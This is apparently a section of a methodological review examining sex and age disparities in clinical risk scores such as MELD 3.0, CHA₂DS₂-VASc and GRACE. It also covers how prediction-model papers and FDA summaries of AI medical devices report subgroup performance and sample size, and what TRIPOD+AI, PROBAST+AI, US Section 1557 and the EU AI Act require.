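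MELD 3.0 corrects a risk estimate, and the evidence for it came from comparing scores with deaths. It correctly reclassified 15% of women and 4% of men. A simulation of the waiting list predicted 7,788 deaths with the new score and 7,850 with the old one, a reduction of only 0.8%. A large improvement in classification may therefore prevent few deaths when the number of livers stays the same.

*Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, 2026) compared real patients who joined the US waiting list before and after the change.

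| Period of joining the list | Patients | 180-day survival, women | 180-day survival, men | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 to July 2023 | 11,463 | 92.94% | 93.89% | 0.95 |
| July 2023 to September 2024 | 15,619 | 92.26% | 92.77% | 0.51 |

Di Napoli and colleagues conclude that MELD 3.0 failed to close the gap, but their figures leave this uncertain. The gap narrowed by 0.44 points, and their standard errors give an interval for this change from 1.9 points narrower to 1.1 points wider, so the gap may have closed completely or grown. They report a p-value below 0.0001 for the later gap, but the same standard errors give an interval from −0.6 to 1.6 points, which includes zero.

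Survival fell in both sexes after the change, so something besides the score probably changed too. Comparing the change in women with the change in men removes influences that affect both equally, such as a shortage of donors, but not influences that affect only one sex. The median height of patients also fell by two centimetres, and small patients have trouble finding a liver that fits. The paper gives the length of both periods as 443 days, but its dates correspond to 324 and 417 days.

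Survival on the waiting list is also an incomplete measure of fairness, because patients who receive a transplant leave the analysis. *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation* reports that after Germany adopted an earlier version of MELD, women's death rate while waiting was 14% lower than men's. But women were less likely to get a transplant, so they spent longer at risk. Within two years, 23.9% of women and 24.3% of men had died or become too ill for the operation. A study of deaths on the list alone would have suggested that women had an advantage.

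Sex may also be a crude substitute for the characteristics that put women at a disadvantage. MELD 3.0 gives a tall woman the same 1.33 points as a short one, although studies link higher mortality on the waiting list to a height below 166 cm. Di Napoli and colleagues cite an analysis finding that one or two extra points for the shortest 8% of candidates would reduce the disparity. Adding height to the ranking would direct help more precisely, but it would correct for access to suitable livers rather than disease severity.

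No version of MELD includes age. Among patients with a score above 34, 180-day survival was 65% for those aged 65 and over and 87.5% for those aged 18 to 35. Di Napoli and colleagues consider it unethical to leave age out. Their data show that older patients have a higher risk than younger patients with the same score, which supports a new risk estimate. Whether older patients should also move up the transplant list depends on how much longer they live with a transplant than without one, and on how the dispute over fairness targets is resolved.

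### A stroke score with and without sex

Doctors use CHA₂DS₂-VASc to decide which patients with atrial fibrillation should take anticoagulants, drugs that prevent strokes but can cause serious bleeding. The score gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease, age 65 to 74 and female sex, and two points each for an earlier stroke and age 75 or over. In 2024, the European Society of Cardiology recommended CHA₂DS₂-VA, a version without the point for sex.

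Removing the point need not change anyone's treatment. The usual threshold is two points for men and three for women. If V is the score without sex, a woman's full score is V + 1, and

V + 1 ≥ 3 exactly when V ≥ 2

The separate thresholds therefore cancel the extra point, and the new score with one threshold of two gives every patient the same recommendation as before. Recommendations change only where doctors had used a threshold of two for both sexes. *Stroke Risk Stratification in Incident Atrial Fibrillation* reports that 3.2% of women, about 46 in a cohort of 3,370 patients, scored below two on the new score. The cohort's average age was about 80, so nearly all patients had two points for age alone. In a younger group, more women would fall below the threshold.

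The evidence for the point for female sex was mixed from the start. *Refining the CHA2DS2VASc risk stratification scheme* describes criticism that the original cohort, which recruited patients in 2003 and 2004, was too small to establish new risk factors. A later Swedish study found no extra risk in women under 65 without other risk factors, so one point for all women cannot represent a difference that depends on age.

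A much larger study did show a higher risk in women overall. Tomasdottir, Friberg and colleagues (2019), in *Risk of ischemic stroke and utility of CHA2DS2‐VASc score*, studied 231,077 Swedish patients who were not taking anticoagulants. After adjustment for the score's other risk factors, women had a stroke rate 1.53 times that of men (1.49 to 1.58). The interval is too narrow for chance to explain the difference, but bias could still explain some of it. The women had a median age of 82 and the men 75, and the score treats everyone aged 75 and over alike. Suppose the stroke rate rises by 5% with each year of age, and women aged 75 and over are on average four years older than the men in that group. Adjusting only for the score's age bands would then leave a ratio of 1.05⁴, or 1.22, even if women and men of the same age had the same risk.

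The difference in stroke risk between the sexes also changed over time. *Comparing CHA2DS2-VA and CHA2DS2-VASc scores for stroke risk stratification* followed 144,879 Finnish patients from 2007 to 2018. At the beginning, women had a higher stroke risk than men, and CHA2DS2-VASc, which includes sex, performed better. By 2017–2018, the difference in risk had almost disappeared, and CHA2DS2-VA, which omits sex, was marginally better on most measures. With a cohort this large, the change is unlikely to be due to small numbers.

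A comparison over time cannot show why the gap closed. Women's untreated risk may have fallen, or doctors may have given anticoagulants to more of the women at high risk, so the women left untreated were healthier. If treatment closed the gap, removing sex from the score could undo some of the progress by making women appear to need treatment less.

British data also favour the version without sex, but for a less relevant outcome. *Assessment of Blood Endothelial Cell Biomarkers in Women and Men* cites a comparison by Champsi and others in 28,623 women and 50,228 men that counted strokes, other clots and death from any cause as a single outcome. Anticoagulants cannot prevent most deaths in a population of this age, so a score that predicts this combined outcome slightly better may not be better for selecting patients for treatment.

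The European recommendation rests on expert consensus. *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation*, a review that favours considering sex, says the recommendation was made because the extra point for women complicates decisions and does not suit some transgender and nonbinary patients. The review argues that women have specific risk factors, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy and hormone therapy, and that undertreatment of women was one reason for including sex. But undertreatment is a poor reason to add a point to a risk score. If doctors treat women less often than men at the same risk, raising women's scores makes the estimates wrong and does not explain why doctors treat women less often.

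*Clinical implications of the recalibrated CHA₂DS₂-VA score for women after ischemic stroke* reports that 11 of 81 women and one of 80 men scored one or less on the new version, below the treatment threshold. All these patients had already had a stroke, so the score misses some women who go on to have one. But the study does not include women with the same low scores who did not have a stroke, so it cannot show whether low-scoring women's risk was high enough to justify treatment.

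### GRACE and early treatment after a heart attack

The GRACE score estimates the risk of death in patients with a heart attack or unstable angina, and doctors use it to decide who needs an early examination of the heart's arteries. *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain* describes the original 2003 version, which researchers developed in 11,389 patients and which had a c-statistic of 0.83. This version has eight predictors, including creatinine and markers of heart damage such as troponin, but not sex. Creatinine and these markers tend to be lower in women, so a score that interprets them the same way for everyone could underestimate women's risk, as the older MELD score did.

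In 2022, Florian Wenzl and others found such an error in data from about 400,000 British patients with the kinds of heart attack and angina for which the timing of treatment depends on risk. The version then in use, GRACE 2.0, underestimated women's risk of dying in hospital. Its c-statistic was 0.82 in women and 0.86 in men. The researchers developed a new version, GRACE 3.0, that accounts for sex differences, and tested it in 20,727 Swiss patients. Its c-statistic was 0.87 in women and 0.91 in men, so ranking improved in both sexes but the gap stayed the same. GRACE 3.0 also moved many women into the high-risk group, for which guidelines recommend early examination and treatment.

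These data justify a new risk estimate for women. They do not show that women newly classed as high-risk live longer if doctors examine their arteries earlier, because the researchers compared estimates with deaths and did not assign treatment. This question is more important because artery procedures appeared to benefit women less in High-STEACS, although that comparison was not randomised. A trial could assign women whom only the new score classes as high-risk to early or later examination. It would need about 4,000 women if 10% would otherwise have an event and early examination prevented a quarter of these events. Testing whether the benefit differs from that in men would take several times as many patients.

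## What published models report and what rules require

Researchers found the errors in the older MELD and GRACE scores by comparing estimates with outcomes separately in women and men. For most other models, doctors depend on what the developers publish, and surveys show that developers often don't report results by sex and age or explain their sample size.

### Results by sex and age in published papers

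*Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 highly cited papers on risk models, 23 for cardiovascular disease and 22 for covid-19. None reported a fairness metric, such as the gap in sensitivity or false-positive rate between groups. Six of the cardiovascular papers (26%) and two of the covid-19 papers (9%) built separate models for women and men. Another 14 cardiovascular papers and 19 covid-19 papers used sex as a predictor.

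Error rates can differ between groups even when a model is perfectly calibrated, so the absence of these metrics is less worrying than it sounds. Calibration by sex and age would be more useful, but Rountree and colleagues do not count how many papers reported it. They say only that comparing performance between groups, for example by c-statistic, was somewhat common.

A larger review, *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, covers 545 validation studies of AI products for radiology. Of these, 392 gave the number of patients by age, sex or ethnicity, but only 83 (15% of the total) reported how well the product worked in any such group. Six of those 83 did not give the size of the groups.

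### Reasons for the sample size

Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, reviewed 119 papers from July 2020 that used logistic regression to develop a model. Only nine (8%) justified their sample size. They could calculate the minimum sample size under Riley's three criteria for 94 of the models, and 69 of these (73%) fell short. The median study had 75 fewer events than it needed. In 24 studies, the sample was too small even to estimate the average risk to within five percentage points.

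Readers could not identify the studies that were too small from the c-statistic. Its median was 0.83 in those studies and 0.84 in the others. In 21 of the 94 studies, the only available c-statistic came from the patients used to build the model, so overfitting may have inflated it.

These minimums apply to the average patient, so even the 25 studies that met them may have been too small to give precise estimates for women over 75. The review also covers only one month, about a year after the criteria appeared. Shamsutdinova and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most published models still have inadequate samples, but they cite only this review and one from 2016 as evidence.

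Recent reviews of single conditions suggest that little has changed, although these reviews are small and include older papers. In *Risk prediction models for postoperative infections in patients with hip fractures*, three of 17 studies explained their sample size, as did two of seven in *Machine learning-based prediction model for postpartum stress urinary incontinence risk*. None of these 24 studies discussed health inequalities between groups, and only one of 36 did in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*. The proportion was highest in *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses*, where five of 30 studies of oesophageal cancer considered fairness.

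### Public summaries of AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually publishes a summary of the evidence when it authorises a medical device. Its list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries up to June 2026, counting each authorised update separately, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

Three reviews counted how many summaries give information by sex or age: *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025); *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025); and *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025).

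| Review | Devices | What it counted | By sex | By age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691, cleared up to July 2023 | Performance in each group | 49 (7%) | 37 (5%) |
| Windecker and colleagues | 505 with a clinical study, listed up to August 2024 | Any information on groups | 145 (29%) | 117 (23%) |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168, authorised in 2024 | Who the patients were | 73 (43%) | – |

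The percentages rise down the table partly because the definitions become looser. Only the first row shows how often a reader could learn whether a device works equally well in women and men. The second row leaves out 398 devices whose summaries reported no clinical study, and including them would lower the share with information by sex to 16%.

Reporting has improved, however. Lin and colleagues found that 2.5% of summaries before 2021 reported performance by group, compared with 19.3% since then. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) still describes reporting across 519 summaries from 2021 to 2025 as limited and uneven. In Japan, none of the 20 products reviewed in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* came with performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity.

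Sample sizes appeared in 323 of the 691 summaries (47%), with a median of 300 patients. If half of 300 patients are women and a fifth of those women have the disease, the study includes 30 women with it. A device that detects the disease in 27 of them has an estimated sensitivity of 90% in women, with a 95% confidence interval from 73% to 98%. Results by sex would therefore often be imprecise even if every manufacturer published them.

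Lui and Wang (2026) point out in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* that manufacturers submit more to the FDA than the agency publishes, so a gap in a public summary does not show that the FDA ignored the issue. Three quarters of the devices are for radiology, and many of them analyse images instead of estimating future risk. The figures are therefore weak evidence about models such as PREVENT.

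### How researchers misread small groups

Publishing results by group helps only if researchers interpret them correctly. *Predicting 3-month prognosis of cerebral venous thrombosis* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for patients with a blood clot in the veins that drain the brain, which uses five markers of inflammation to predict a poor outcome three months after discharge. The researchers tested whether the relationship between predicted risk and outcome differed by sex (p = 0.42) or age (p = 0.22), and concluded that the model was "consistent and unbiased".

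A non-significant test does not show that a model is fair, and this sample was small. The external validation included 152 patients, 46 of whom had a poor outcome. If the rate was the same in both sexes, about 18 of the 61 women had a poor outcome. With that few events, an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of exactly 1 among women would have a confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

The interaction test also could not detect the simplest kind of error, such as underestimating every woman's risk by the same amount. The relationship between predicted risk and outcome could still have the same slope in both sexes. In the same regression, which did test for a difference in level, women and men with the same predicted risk had different outcomes (p = 0.042). Huang and colleagues suggest that biology or healthcare might explain this difference. Whatever its cause, it is a weak sign of miscalibration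 in at least one sex, because the regression tested several characteristics.

They also compared c-statistics between patients under 50 (0.87, 0.82 to 0.91) and older patients (0.84, 0.78 to 0.89). Because the intervals overlapped, they saw no strong evidence of unequal performance, and they then described the results as supporting the model's fairness. But overlapping intervals do not show that performance is equal. If two independent estimates have the same standard error s, their 95% intervals overlap until the estimates differ by 3.92s, but the difference is already significant at 2.77s. Small groups have wide intervals, which overlap especially easily.

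The older group must have been very small, because three quarters of the patients in this validation were 47.5 or younger. At most 38 were 50 or over, and about 11 of those would have had a poor outcome. With these numbers, the standard formula gives an interval from about 0.70 to 0.98, nearly three times as wide as the published one. Huang and colleagues call the group analyses exploratory and say that their development sample of 350 patients was too small, since Riley's formula required about 480.

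Small groups can also produce results that look too good. In *Ensemble learning approach with explainable AI for improved heart disease prediction*, Adekoya, Saeed and colleagues (2025) tested a model on 61 patients from the Cleveland data, a common machine learning benchmark of 303 patient records. The c-statistic was 1.00 in women and in the youngest of three age groups.

The published percentages imply that the test included about 20 women, seven of whom had heart disease. If the true c-statistic in women were 0.95, the same as the result in men, and the scores followed normal distributions, a sample this small would still give a perfect 1.00 about one time in five. The model ranked the women perfectly but missed two of the seven with heart disease at the threshold used.

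In the tables reported by Adekoya and colleagues, the c-statistic ranged between groups from 0.85 to 1.00 in the Cleveland data and from 0.59 to 0.76 in a larger dataset from the Framingham study. These ranges contradict their statement that performance varied by less than 5% between groups. They warn that the near-perfect figures reflect small groups. In the youngest Framingham group, the model identified none of the patients with heart disease.

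Harris and colleagues were more careful with their model for people who use cocaine or methamphetamine. They chose the groups for their fairness analysis in advance, partly by size, and limited their conclusion to the race and sex groups with enough patients to evaluate. They reported an O/E ratio of 1.21 in the 261 patients who used both drugs, and said that the model might underestimate risk in this group but that they had too little data to be sure. If about 30% of these patients had an event, the confidence interval would be about 1.00 to 1.46, so the possible underestimate is worth checking in new patients.

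The analysis still lacks results by age, although age was the strongest predictor, and its results by sex come from the development data. The methods section also describes a ratio above 1 as overestimation, when it means underestimation. The interpretation in the results section is correct.

### TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins and others published in 2024, is a checklist of what researchers should report about a prediction model. Four of its items bear directly on small groups. Researchers should:

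- describe known health inequalities between groups
- explain how they arrived at the sample size and why it was sufficient
- describe anything they did to make the model fair
- report performance with confidence intervals, including for key groups

The fairness item seems difficult to meet even outside risk prediction. In *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, a review of software that reads pathology reports, only one of nine studies met it fully.

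PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a tool for judging whether a study's results are likely to be biased. According to *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, it covers four areas (participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis), with separate questions about building a model and about testing it. Dhiman and colleagues note that the original PROBAST included a question about whether a study had "a reasonable number of participants with the outcome".

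Neither tool sets a minimum number of patients or events per group. A paper could therefore satisfy the TRIPOD+AI item on groups by reporting a c-statistic of 1.00 in 20 women, with a confidence interval. Shamsutdinova and colleagues leave fairness measures in their sample-size program to future work, so researchers who want a target for each group need a method such as Riley's calculation of individual uncertainty intervals.

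### US and EU rules

The main US and EU rules set no minimum number of patients or events per group. The US rule on patient care decision support tools, issued in May 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, applies to hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding. As issued, it forbids them to discriminate by sex, age, race, colour, national origin or disability through their use of these tools. The rule covers simple formulas as well as AI. From May 2025, they also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

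The rule does not ban sex or age as predictors. But a search for models that use these characteristics as inputs can miss errors caused by leaving one out. Versions of the MELD score before 3.0 underestimated women's risk and used neither sex nor age, so such a search would have missed them, though it would find MELD 3.0, which corrects the error. The general ban on discrimination covers all of these versions.

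FDA guidance is not binding. The agency's January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers report performance for relevant groups, including by sex and age. Lui and Wang describe earlier FDA principles that call for attention to performance in groups and for representative test data. A 2016 US law excludes some software from device regulation if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so a simple risk calculator may reach patients without FDA review.

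The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to have statistical properties suited to the groups on whom the system will be used. Developers must also examine the data for possible biases. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale.

Representative data can still contain too few events. In the earlier example of women under 50, a representative sample of 5,000 patients would include only 15 events among these women, and the interval around an O/E ratio of 1.00 would be 0.61 to 1.65. Oversampling these women would help, but it would make the data less representative.

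As of December 2026, medical device manufacturers do not yet have to meet these requirements. The Act as adopted applies them from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until August 2028 at the latest.
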